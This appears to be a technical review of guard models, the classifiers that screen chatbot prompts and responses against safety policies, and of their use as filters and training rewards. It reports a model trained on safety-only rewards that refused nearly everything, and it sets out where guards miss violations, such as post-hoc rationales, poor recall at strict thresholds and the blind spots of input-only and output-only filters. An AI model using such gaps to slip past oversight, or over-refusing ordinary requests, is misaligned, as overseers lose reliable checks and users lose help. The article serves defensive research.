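# Reasoning guard models as filters and reward signals in language-model safety pipelines

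## Guard models and the places they can stand

A guard model, or guard, is a classifier that decides whether a piece of text breaks a written set of rules, called the safety policy. The text is usually a user's prompt to a chatbot, the chatbot's response, or both. The policy might forbid medical advice, instructions for making weapons, or anything else the company running the chatbot wants to keep out. Companies place guards around the language model that answers users (the served model) so that software can stop a bad exchange before it does harm. Developers also use guards during training to grade the answers of the model being trained.

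Some guards output only a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". A reasoning guard first writes out how the policy applies to the text, then gives its label. Label-only guards came first, and much of what researchers know about guards comes from them.

### What goes in and what comes out

Llama Guard, a label-only guard that Meta released in December 2023, has a typical design. Its input, as described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), has four parts: numbered categories of violation with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required answer format. The same model judges both parties, and only the wording of the instruction changes. In the paper's worked example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant answers, "Go to the zoo, steal one." The correct output is "safe" for the user and "unsafe" for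 the assistant, with the code for criminal planning on a second line after "unsafe".

The guard model's output contains a verdict and a category. Software can also get a score by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" before it prints one of them. *ThinkSafe* (2026) turns these probabilities into a training reward between 0 and 1.

A guard is roughly a function from policy, prompt and response to verdict, category and score, though few guards use all of these inputs and outputs. *ProGuard* (2025) covers images as well as text and makes the response optional, so the guard can judge a prompt before any answer exists. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) produces three labels at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) adds a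 middle verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the setting. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes a list of separate policies and returns a verdict of compliance or violation on each.

A guard can learn a policy from labeled examples instead of reading it as text in its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that for traditional classifiers, people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier learns the boundary from the examples alone. Changing the rules then requires new labels and retraining, whereas an operator can edit a policy in the prompt in minutes.

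A reasoning guard writes a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. The model generates each word from the words before it, so these steps can change the answer. Researchers first obtained such steps by prompting. Since OpenAI's o1 series of 2024, developers have also trained models explicitly to produce them (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*). The extra text takes time to generate, and *LPG* (2026) found explicit reasoning in guards to be more than ten times slower.

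### Three neighbours that are easy to confuse with a guard

Even without a guard, a served model usually refuses many harmful requests because its developer trained it to. OpenAI combines trained refusals with separate classifiers, which it calls defence in depth. Other software can act on a guard's verdict, whereas a refusal is just more text in the conversation. An operator can also replace or retune a guard without changing the served model. Safety training does change the served model, and Wang and colleagues report that it can reduce a reasoning model's general ability, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax.

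A reward model also reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, but the number usually measures general quality, learned from people's preferences between answers. A dangerous answer may score well if it is clear and well organised, so training set-ups often score safety and quality separately. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025), for example, takes its safety signal from Llama Guard 2 and its helpfulness signal from a separate reward model, and adds them. A single model can also combine features of both. The model in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) takes a written safety policy as input, like a guard, and returns both a label and a graded reward.

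A guard differs even less from a general LLM judge, which is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate something. With the right prompt, a judge accepts the same inputs as a guard and returns the same outputs, but a guard has specialised training and is often smaller. Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested both kinds on five public safety benchmarks and a test set of their own. OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-20b averaged 87.4 on F1, an accuracy measure explained below. The guard that OpenAI fine-tuned from it averaged 90.5 at low reasoning effort and 90.0 at medium, but only 82.0 at high. Gemma-4-26b, a general model with no guard training, reached 90.3, level with the best setting of AdaGuard, which uses a smaller model. On these tests, a guard is mostly a cheaper way to get a verdict that a good general model could also give.

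### One request, three positions

Suppose a company runs a guard on both sides of its chatbot, and a user asks the earlier question about how to buy a tiger. An input filter judges the prompt before the served model's answer goes out. The question breaks no rule, so it passes. The served model tells the user to steal a tiger from the zoo. An output filter judges the response and finds criminal planning, so the surrounding software withholds the answer and shows a stock message. The software could instead ask the served model to try again or send the case to a person, because the guard supplies only a verdict and the developer decides how to act on it. With only the input filter, the bad answer would have reached the user.

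Many output filters are exchange filters, which receive the prompt together with the response because an answer like "yes, twice a day" means little without the question. A streaming filter judges the response piece by piece while the served model is still generating it.

The last position is in training, where no user is waiting for a reply. The developer gives the tiger question to a model under training, which produces several answers. The guard judges each answer, and software converts each verdict into a number, called a guard reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts, without being given a correct answer to copy.

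Papers on reinforcement learning call the model under training "the policy", which is easy to confuse with a safety policy, so "the trained model" is clearer. The term "guard reward" can also confuse readers, because developers train many reasoning guards by reinforcement learning too. In *RSafe* (2025), the trained model is the guard itself, and the reward depends on whether its label matches the correct one. With a guard reward, the guard scores the trained model's outputs.

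A guard model used as a filter affects only the exchange it checks. Wrongly blocking a harmless question deprives one user of one answer but leaves the served model unchanged. When the guard supplies a reward signal instead, its judgments change the model's weights and therefore affect every later exchange. If a guard consistently marks frank medical answers as unsafe, a model trained with its rewards can become evasive about medicine in general, including in products where the guard never runs. The benefits also carry over, since a model that has learned to answer safely doesn't need the guard to do so. An operator can quickly switch off a bad filter, but undoing a bad reward means going back to an earlier copy of the model or training again.

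Researchers disagree about whether a guard built for filtering can also supply the reward signal for training. Jiang and colleagues argue that it cannot, because label-only guards give probabilities bunched at the extremes and reasoning judges give probabilities that are too flat, so neither gives the trained model a signal for small improvements. The Qwen Team nevertheless trained a model using only the verdicts of Qwen3Guard, a label-only guard, with a reward of 1 for safe and 0 for anything else. The model became far safer, as measured by a different guard, but it refused nearly everything until the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals. Jiang and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong, although they do predict that such signals lead to over-refusal.

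### How to measure a guard

In this illustrative example, a guard scores 100 prompts, 20 harmful and 80 harmless. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every prompt that scores above it.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged (of 20) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 80) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 2 | 60% | 2.5% | 86% | 0.71 |
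| Middle | 16 | 8 | 80% | 10% | 67% | 0.73 |
| Low | 19 | 20 | 95% | 25% | 49% | 0.64 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, 16 out of 20 in the middle row. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 8 out of 80. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 16 out of 24. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high. (Papers often multiply it by 100.) Each row is an operating point, which is the same guard with the same weights run at a different threshold. F1 is highest in the middle row, but an operator who screens for help with biological weapons may well prefer the low threshold, and a homework service the high one.

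Precision and F1 also depend on how common harmful prompts are in the test set. If only 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a guard with the middle row's recall and false-positive rate flags 80 harmful prompts and 990 harmless ones, and its precision drops from 67% to about 7%. Benchmarks tend to have a much higher share of harmful prompts. Nearly half were harmful in the labelled data from which Inan and colleagues drew their training and test examples. A high F1 on such a set is a poor guide to how many flags will be correct in ordinary traffic.

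Not every guard lets the operator choose a threshold. Inan and colleagues preferred to report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, but could not compute it for GPT-4 because it gave them only a label and no probability. Qwen3Guard offers a coarse substitute for a threshold through its middle verdict, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On prompts from Aegis, a benchmark with a strict policy, the largest version has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation benchmark, the order reverses, with 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. F1 therefore partly measures whether the guard applies the same policy as the people who labelled the test. The Qwen Team's headline averages use the better mode for each benchmark, a choice that is harder for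 an operator to make with unlabelled traffic.

### From fixed categories to written policies

The first guards were tools for moderating websites. Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation API assign scores for a fixed list of categories. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that they were not designed for the long contexts of chatbot conversations. Inan and colleagues also objected that none of these tools distinguished the risk in a user's request from the risk in an assistant's reply. To address this, they built Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on part of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. It became the early template for open guard models, and label-only successors such as WildGuard and ShieldGemma followed in 2024.

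Reasoning guards arrived in early 2025. In GuardReasoner, one of the first, Liu and colleagues criticized existing guards for giving results without explanations and struggling with new kinds of harm. ThinkGuard and the multilingual X-Guard appeared the same year.

By late 2025 the emphasis had moved to guards that read a custom policy at run time. A business may care about things that no standard list of harms includes. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) cite Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. They trained a guard on 40,000 different policies and made its reasoning optional. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from whatever policy the developer writes.

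Llama Guard already took its categories from the prompt, and Inan and colleagues tested it with other people's categories, but earlier guards did not apply custom rules reliably. When Hoover and colleagues gave the later Llama Guard 3 their custom rules as an extra category, it reached an F1 of only 13.1% on their test set. Researchers also disagree on which guards belong to the newer group. Kazemi Rad and colleagues include Qwen3Guard, whereas *OwlSight* (2026) ran Qwen3Guard with its built-in categories and passed custom criteria only to gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4.

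AdaGuard, from October 2026, combines both developments by reading policies at run time and writing reasoning only for those it rates as difficult to apply. Label-only classifiers are still used alongside such models. OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the written policy. In some domains, OpenAI also runs small, fast classifiers first to choose what its own reasoning guard will examine.

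## How reasoning guards reach a verdict, and what the reasoning adds

A label-only guard computes P(*y* | *x*), the probability of a verdict *y* given the text under review *x*. A reasoning guard first samples a written rationale *r* from P(*r* | *x*), then samples *y* from P(*y* | *x*, *r*). The value of the rationale depends on how much P(*y* | *x*, *r*) differs from the same model's P(*y* | *x*) and whether the differences are improvements. Researchers disagree about both, partly because they have tested guards that learned to reason in quite different ways.

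### Three ways to build a reasoning guard

Liu and colleagues trained GuardReasoner to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o. They took four public datasets that contained labels but no explanations, gave GPT-4o each prompt and response with the correct labels, and told it to write the steps leading to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples, averaging 3.6 steps each. They then fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to reproduce the steps followed by the labels.

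A further training stage concentrated on hard cases. The fine-tuned guard judged each training example several times, with some randomness in its output, and an example counted as hard if some attempts were right and others wrong. Liu and colleagues paired a right attempt with a wrong one and applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text in a pair more likely relative to the other. They gave more weight to examples with more wrong attempts. An attempt counted as right if its label was correct, so the preferred text could contain a muddled argument.

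The method in *RSafe* uses no example rationales at all. The prompt lists the safety categories and tells the model to reason step by step before answering. The model attempts each example several times, and each attempt earns a reward

ρ = α*f* + (1 − α)*a*

where *f* is 1 if the output follows the required format, *a* is 1 if the format and the label are both correct, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.2 and the guard makes three attempts. One is correct, one is well formed but has the wrong label, and one is malformed. Their rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0, with an average of 0.4. The training algorithm subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves +0.6, −0.2 and −0.4, and then makes the correct output more likely and the other two less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the differences are zero and the example teaches the model nothing. The content of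 the reasoning never enters the reward. The hope is that good reasoning leads to correct labels more often than bad reasoning does, so that training on labels improves both.

Other guards, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are trained to apply whatever policy they receive at run time. Two guards of this kind, from separate research groups, are both named AdaGuard. One is the guard from Kazemi Rad and colleagues described earlier. The other, presented by Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *AdaGuard: An Adaptive Guard Model with User-Defined Policies*, judges AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email or a file system. It takes a policy of 1 to 100 rules and a record of what the agent did, then writes an analysis followed by a list of the rules the agent broke.

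To train such a guard to use the policy text, developers need data in which the policy changes the answer. Feng and colleagues took records of agent behaviour and altered a permission, threshold or exception in the policy while leaving the record unchanged. In other examples, they kept the policy and changed what the agent had done, or shuffled and renamed the rules, which should change nothing of substance. After fine-tuning on these examples, they used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for exactly the right list of rules, partial credit for an overlapping list and −1 for malformed output. Because the list is much shorter than the analysis, they fixed its share of the training signal at two thirds.

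The approaches overlap a good deal. RSafe also accepts a custom policy at run time, and Feng and colleagues train their AdaGuard with both imitation and reinforcement learning.

### One post under two policies

Suppose a tenant writes on a website: "My landlord has kept my deposit for six months. I know where he lives, and I'll be on his doorstep every evening until he pays. Who's coming?"

If the website belongs to a tenants' union, its policy might forbid threats of violence but allow members to organise peaceful protests, including against named landlords. A reasoning guard could first note that "I know where he lives" can be a threat, but that in the rest of the sentence the tenant plans to stand at a door and ask for money. Since the post mentions no violence and invites others to join, the guard could then conclude that the exception for protests applies and return the verdict "allowed".

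Now suppose the same post appears on a neighbourhood app whose policy forbids encouraging repeated, unwanted contact with a private individual at home, whatever the reason. "Every evening" makes the contact repeated, the doorstep places it at the person's home, and "Who's coming?" encourages others to join. The kept deposit doesn't excuse the post because the policy makes no exception for motive, so the verdict is "violation".

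A guard that reads each site's policy can be right on both sites, while a guard with a fixed definition of harassment would be wrong on one of them. If the union later decides that protests must take place at business premises, editing its policy should reverse the first verdict without retraining the guard.

However, a label-only guard can also receive the policy as input and, in principle, match its conditions to the post internally before giving a label. The example therefore shows why a guard should read the policy, but not whether it also needs to write out its reasoning. Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard to run with or without written reasoning.

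### The case for writing it down

Supporters of reasoning guards point out that rules change after training. *RSafe* gives the example of a user who asks how to download Netflix shows without paying. A guard trained on categories such as violence lets the request through because it never learned to treat such requests as harmful. A guard that reasons from a rule on copyright can work out that the rule applies. Supporters also argue that many verdicts depend on context that a quick judgment misses, as with a slur in a video game or a graphic description in a court case. A written rationale also gives a human reviewer something to check, unlike a bare label.

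The most direct test of the claim about new rules comes from NVIDIA. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same dataset with and without rationales written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They tested the resulting guards on standard safety benchmarks and on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, financial advice, tax advice and attempts to hijack the model's instructions. CoSA has policies that can contradict the training rules, such as one in which a game studio permits slurs. The table gives F1 scores.

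| Guard | Standard benchmarks | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Both custom sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and run without reasoning | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| Trained and run with reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| Trained and run with one sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Trained on both kinds of example, run without reasoning | 0.847 | 0.877 | 0.832 | 0.855 |
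| Trained on both kinds of example, run with reasoning | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.868 |

Reasoning adds about three points on custom policies, nearly all of it from CoSA. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the tiny gain on DynaGuardrail to its overlap with the rules in the training data. The gain on CoSA is more than six points, about three times the standard deviation they found when the reasoning guard judged the same items repeatedly. This gain is probably real, although that standard deviation doesn't include variation between training runs.

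Half of the training examples for the guard in the last two rows included rationales, and a marker in the prompt switches its reasoning on or off. Even with reasoning off, it beats the guard trained without rationales on the standard benchmarks. Turning reasoning on adds 1.3 points on custom policies but nothing on the standard benchmarks. Some of the benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from training on rationales, and a guard can keep that part without generating rationales in use.

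Better training data can also improve a guard's performance on custom policies. Sreedhar and colleagues added conversations labelled for whether the assistant stayed on the topics its instructions allowed. This raised a reasoning guard's custom-policy F1 from 0.871 to 0.893, a gain about two thirds as large as the one from reasoning itself.

Rationales help most when labels are scarce. The reasoning guard reached 0.864 on custom policies after 50 rounds of training on only 500 examples, above the label-only guard trained on the full dataset. OpenAI says an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. The advantage of reasoning should therefore be largest when a rule is new, since it may not have even 500 labelled examples, and shrink as people label more cases.

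Feng and colleagues' AdaGuard results show how much training on varied policies matters, but not how much the reasoning contributes. Their 8B guard started from a version of Qwen3Guard, which outputs only labels. On DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues' test of custom rules, the original 8B Qwen3Guard caught 2% of violations even with the policy in its prompt, while AdaGuard caught 75%. Feng and colleagues didn't train a version that skips the analysis, so the improvement could come entirely from the new training data. AdaGuard was also much more accurate on its developers' own test set (89.5%) than on DynaBench (76.8%), where DynaGuard-8B reached 80.1%. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each rule and no analysis, had the highest DynaBench accuracy at 83.6%. How Jev computes its probabilities is not public, but a guard can evidently judge custom rules well without giving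 the user a rationale.

### The same model with and without its reasoning

Published comparisons between reasoning guards and older guards usually involve models that differ in more than reasoning. On harmful prompts, GuardReasoner-8B averages an F1 of 81.1 and Llama Guard 3 averages 68.5, but the two were also trained on different data. Na (2026) set out to vary only the reasoning in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*. Na trained two versions of a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model on the GuardReasoner training set, one to write the rationale and then the labels, and the other to write only the labels. Both versions used the same optimiser and number of passes through the data. Na repeated each run with three random seeds and tested the results on 13 public test sets.

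The version with reasoning averaged 81.35 F1 and the version without it 81.42, which is effectively the same because the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 0.4. On T5, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97. Na treats that result as weaker evidence, because T5 may be bad at generating a verdict after writing a long text. GuardReasoner's second training stage doesn't appear to add much at the 1B size either. Plain fine-tuning scored 81.93, and the released GuardReasoner-1B scored 82.05.

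Na also trained LeanGuard, a label-only guard built on an encoder, which is a model that processes the whole input at once and outputs scores instead of text. LeanGuard has 395 million parameters, about a third as many as the Llama model, and averaged 82.90. Its base model is newer, so Na claims only that a label-only guard is sufficient, not that skipping the reasoning made it score higher. Na estimates that LeanGuard takes about a hundredth of the compute to run.

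The controlled result is narrower than Na's conclusion that reasoning doesn't help at either 1.24 or 3 billion parameters. At the larger size, Na compared the released GuardReasoner-3B, which scored 82.50, with the much smaller encoder, so the models differed in architecture as well as reasoning. The test also used standard categories of harm, on which Sreedhar and colleagues had found a gap of only 0.9 points with an 8B model, and the two studies mostly agree where they overlap.

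Other evidence suggests that reasoning can help a model that is not yet a good guard. In tests by Liu and colleagues, prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its F1 on harmful prompts from 70.0 to 78.0, but raised GPT-4's only from 76.6 to 76.9. Perhaps reasoning helped GPT-4 less because its direct verdicts had fewer errors to correct.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning's Razor* that reasoning generally improves accuracy, which seems to contradict Na. In their tests of models with no guard training, the effect on safety classification varied a lot between models. Reasoning raised the accuracy of a 1B Llama model from 54.5% to 65.8% and that of Qwen2.5-14B from 79.4% to 81.9%. It made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B and lowered the accuracy of an 8B Llama model from 80.0% to 77.7%.

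Chegini and colleagues also fine-tuned the 8B Llama model on the GuardReasoner data. Their figures imply an accuracy of 80.6% with reasoning and about 77% without. This comes closest to contradicting Na's result, but the training probably explains much of the conflict. Chegini and colleagues describe fine-tuning only on examples with rationales, so they seem to have got the lower figure by switching off reasoning in a guard that had learned to depend on it, whereas Na trained a separate model to work without reasoning. An operator who wants a fast guard would train a separate model as Na did, or train one model on examples with and without rationales, as Sreedhar and colleagues did.

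With images the evidence is more mixed. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) introduced ResponseGuard, a 2B label-only guard for text and images, and compared it with GuardReasoner-VL, a 3B reasoning guard trained on the same examples. ResponseGuard was slightly better at judging responses (F1 of 77.31 against 76.56), but the reasoning guard was better at judging prompts (78.71 against 75.91). Most of the gap on prompts came from the two test sets with images, and on text prompts the difference was about one point.

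Na suspects that the label-only guard struggles with images because of the component that converts them for the language model, rather than because it lacks reasoning. When the reasoning guard gave its verdict, it placed only about 6% of its attention (the weight it gives each part of the input) on the image, compared with 47% if attention had been spread evenly. But attention is an imperfect measure of influence, and Na did not test the explanation by retraining the image component. The two guards also differ in base model and training objective, so comparing them can't establish what the reasoning contributes. The comparison does make it hard to argue that a guard needs reasoning to judge a finished response in plain text.

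### Why reasoning can hurt at strict thresholds

The F1 scores above mostly describe each guard at its default threshold. A company that screens all of its traffic may be able to tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless messages, and reasoning does worst under that limit. Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold of their fine-tuned 8B guard until its false-positive rate was no more than 1%. The guard then caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and 13.8% with it. At its default threshold, the reasoning guard had caught 76.9% of harmful items but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones.

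The cause is the distribution of scores. Chegini and colleagues scored a reasoning guard by letting it finish its rationale and then reading the probability that the next word would be "unsafe". By that point the guard has argued for one side, and the probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell in the middle, and wrong verdicts tended to be less confident.

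Here is an invented case with 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages. Both guards catch 80 harmful messages at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Guard with graded scores | Guard with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages flagged at 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Scores of the wrongly flagged messages | Mostly 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Harmful messages caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 50 | 16 |

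A false-positive rate of 1% allows ten false alarms. The operator can bring the first guard within that limit by raising its threshold to, say, 0.8, which removes most of its false alarms and keeps the 50 harmful messages that scored higher. The second guard makes fewer mistakes, but it gives nearly the same score to all 130 messages it flags, whether harmful or harmless. To cut its false alarms from 50 to ten, the operator has to discard four fifths of the flags more or less at random, which leaves only about 16 of the 80 correct ones. The second guard is therefore much worse at a 1% false-positive rate, even though it is more accurate overall.

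Rescaling the scores to make them less extreme would not improve recall at a fixed false-positive rate. That recall depends only on how the guard ranks the messages, which rescaling does not change.

Na found a similar gap with different guards. At a 1% false-positive rate, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Those two guards have different architectures, so Chegini and colleagues' result is better evidence that reasoning causes the gap. In the ResponseGuard tests, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, while ResponseGuard's scores varied enough to show which verdicts were doubtful. When Na set aside the half of the cases with the least confident scores, ResponseGuard's error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%, so an operator could send the doubtful half to a person or a stronger model.

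Asking the guard to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 does not solve the problem. When Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, average recall at the 1% setting was 15.5% with reasoning, and recall was zero on four of the nine safety test sets. Using the probability of the verdict word gave an average of 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain worked better, and raised recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one test set. Across the test sets, running without reasoning still did better.

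Averaging the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it is a more promising remedy, though it requires both runs. For Qwen2.5-32B on safety classification, the average was slightly more accurate than either run alone. Its recall at the 1% setting was 33.0%, compared with 24.1% with reasoning and 36.1% without.

Reasoning does not always lower recall at strict thresholds. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could tell if an answer was faithful to a source document. On one set of questions about Covid-19, QwQ-32B with reasoning wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at the default threshold, so few false alarms had to be removed to meet the 1% limit. At that limit, its recall was 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning. Extreme scores reduce recall at strict thresholds when a guard also raises many false alarms, as the reasoning guards did on the standard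 safety benchmarks.

### Whether the benchmarks are too easy

Na admits that the LeanGuard result could mean either that guards don't need reasoning or that current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to make a difference. The second explanation is a serious objection, because a test that any competent model can pass can't show whether reasoning helps.

Na projected LeanGuard's internal representation of each text onto a single line, and position on that line separated harmful from harmless items with an AUC of 0.926, meaning that a random harmful item ranked above a random harmless one 92.6% of the time. When LeanGuard could see only the first few hundred words of each text, it did about as well as GuardReasoner-1B. Sreedhar and colleagues had a trained guard judge each of its training prompts four times, and it was right all four times on 85% of them.

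But guards have not solved these benchmarks. On SafeRLHF, one of the larger test sets, GuardReasoner-1B has an F1 of only 68.0. Reasoning guards have not pulled ahead there, as they should have if such items needed only more thought. Part of the remaining error may come from guards and labellers applying different policies, which more reasoning can't fix.

The standard benchmarks contain few problems with several steps, and most items consist of one question about one short text. Na predicts that reasoning should help with policies that take several steps to apply, rules that combine with each other, and decisions that require looking something up. Feng and colleagues give an example from agent safety in which one rule forbids an agent to attempt an operation and another forbids it to complete the operation. If the agent tries and the tool returns an error, it has broken the first rule but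 not the second, and the guard can determine this only by following the record to its end. The landlord's post is a milder case, since its verdict depends on an exception. Na also expects reasoning to help with prompts whose intent is unclear, because the reasoning guard's clearest advantages on text in the ResponseGuard comparison were on such prompts.

CoSA comes closest to testing this prediction, and reasoning did help there. It was also the only case where the length of the reasoning clearly mattered. A single sentence of reasoning, about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), did as well as a full rationale of about 300 tokens on standard benchmarks, but it lost most of the gain on CoSA. Elsewhere, longer reasoning has helped little or not at all. Na found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of the multimodal guard's reasoning and whether its verdict was correct. In tests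 by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard did worse at high reasoning effort than at low.

The objection is therefore partly right. Na's result does not carry over to long or unusual policies, and the NVIDIA result gives some reason to expect a different outcome there. But neither side has yet run the decisive experiment, which would train the same model with and without rationales on policies of dozens of interacting rules and compare recall at a strict threshold. Feng and colleagues have suitable data. Their 8B guard maintained 88.4% accuracy on policies with 51 to 100 rules, but we can't tell how much the written analysis contributed without a label-only version for comparison.

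### Whether the rationale causes the verdict

A rationale is most useful to an auditor if the guard actually used it to reach the verdict. *RSafe* describes the guard this way, as one function that produces a rationale and another that turns the rationale into a label. In practice, a single language model does both, and it still has the original text and the policy in its context when it writes the label. It could reach a verdict from the text alone and then write a rationale to match, which researchers call a post-hoc rationale.

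The way these guards are trained gives some reason to doubt their reasoning. GPT-4o was given the correct answers when it wrote GuardReasoner's rationales, as was DeepSeek-R1 when it wrote those for the NVIDIA guards. Sreedhar and colleagues checked 100 of these rationales by hand and found that a frequent fault was explicit mention of the correct label, so they had to filter such cases out. A guard trained on these rationales learns to imitate arguments for a conclusion that was already known. RSafe doesn't learn from another model's rationales, but its reward checks only the format and the label. AdaGuard's reward doesn't check whether the analysis is true either, and Feng and colleagues warn that the analyses are not verified accounts of how the model reached its answer.

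Na argues that the rationales are mostly post-hoc. The guard generates its rationale from the input, so the rationale can't contain any information about the correct label that the input lacks. Na concedes that this proves little, because the rationale could still make the decision easier to compute, just as working through a sum on paper helps people get it right without adding information. To rule that out, Na measured how often a fresh rationale leads to a different verdict. When the guard reasoned about the same input several times, the majority verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. In the ResponseGuard study, two independent rationales led to different verdicts on 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. Na also trained a simple classifier to detect the verdict in the model's internal state at the end of the rationale, then applied it to states near the beginning. The classifier's confidence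 in "harmful" was about 0.67 at both points.

These measurements show that the verdict is stable, but not that the reasoning has no effect on it. If a guard's reasoning reliably led to the right answer, different rationales would produce the same verdict even if the verdict depended on them. The test of internal states is stronger evidence, but a harmful prompt is usually recognisable from its first few words, so early signs of harm don't prove that later reasoning could not have overturned them.

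A better test is to stop the guard partway through its rationale and request an immediate verdict. Chegini and colleagues did this after every token. In one case, an 8B Llama model with no guard training gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe before it reasoned and 99% afterwards. The average probability across many false alarms rose steadily through the rationale, in the fine-tuned guard as well. Some rise was expected because they picked cases that ended in a false alarm, but the probability would have started high if the verdict had been fixed before the rationale began.

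They also found that, without reasoning, the 8B Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 harmless items. Reasoning corrected 705 of these errors and created 63 new false alarms. But the model's overall accuracy fell with reasoning, so it presumably also cleared many harmful items that the direct verdict had caught.

The two sets of findings are compatible if the role of the rationale depends on training. A general model that was never trained as a guard may work out its verdict as it writes the rationale, whereas a guard fine-tuned on a hundred thousand labelled examples has learned to classify most cases directly from the input, so its rationale contributes less. Na tested only guards from the GuardReasoner family, so the question remains open for guards such as RSafe, which learned without example rationales, and for gpt-oss-safeguard with an unfamiliar policy.

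Even a post-hoc rationale has some use for an auditor. A reviewer at the neighbourhood app can check that the cited rule is in the policy and the quoted phrase is in the post, and can overturn the verdict if either is missing. But to find out whether the post would have passed without that phrase, someone has to delete it and run the guard again. Na suggests using a label-only guard for every message and generating explanations only on request. Those explanations would be post-hoc by design, but they may account for a verdict nearly as well as the rationales that guards like GuardReasoner write every time.

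## Guards as filters on inputs, outputs and whole exchanges

An input filter receives only the prompt, an output filter receives only the response, and an exchange filter receives both. Most of the evidence comparing these filters comes from label-only guards, but it is also relevant to reasoning guards, because reasoning can't recover text the guard never received.

### What each filter misses

Suppose a parent types, "My toddler has swallowed some of my blood pressure tablets. How many would be fatal?" An input filter could easily flag this as a request for a lethal dose. If the served model tells the parent to call an ambulance and keep the packet, an output filter would pass the answer because it breaks no sensible policy. Blocking the prompt would deprive the parent of useful advice in an emergency.

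Suppose a user asks how to deal with a wasps' nest in the loft, and the served model recommends setting fire to it. The question is harmless, so an input filter has no reason to flag it. An output filter can catch the answer from its text alone, because the advice is dangerous whatever the question was.

A third user writes, "I've had four pints. Am I all right to drive home?" and the served model replies, "Yes, you'll be fine if you take it slowly." On its own, the reply could be advice to someone going for a run after a cold, so an output filter has no reason to flag it. An input filter might also pass the question, because the obvious answer is no. An exchange filter can flag the exchange because it receives both the question and the reply.

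In principle, an exchange filter can do at least as well as an input or output filter, since it could ignore either the prompt or the answer. But it can't judge the answer until the served model has written some of it, whereas an input filter can stop a request before the model generates anything.

Some violations also appear only in prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training or instructions, and Qwen3Guard applies its jailbreak category only to inputs. If the served model refuses, the response is harmless and an output filter flags nothing. To find users who make repeated attempts, an operator therefore has to check prompts as well.

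### Blocking the prompt or checking the answer

An input filter has to predict what the served model might say. Qwen3Guard's instructions, for example, define a prompt as controversial if, among other things, someone could exploit its potential responses. Two people who agree about which answers are harmful can still disagree about a prompt because one of them trusts the served model more.

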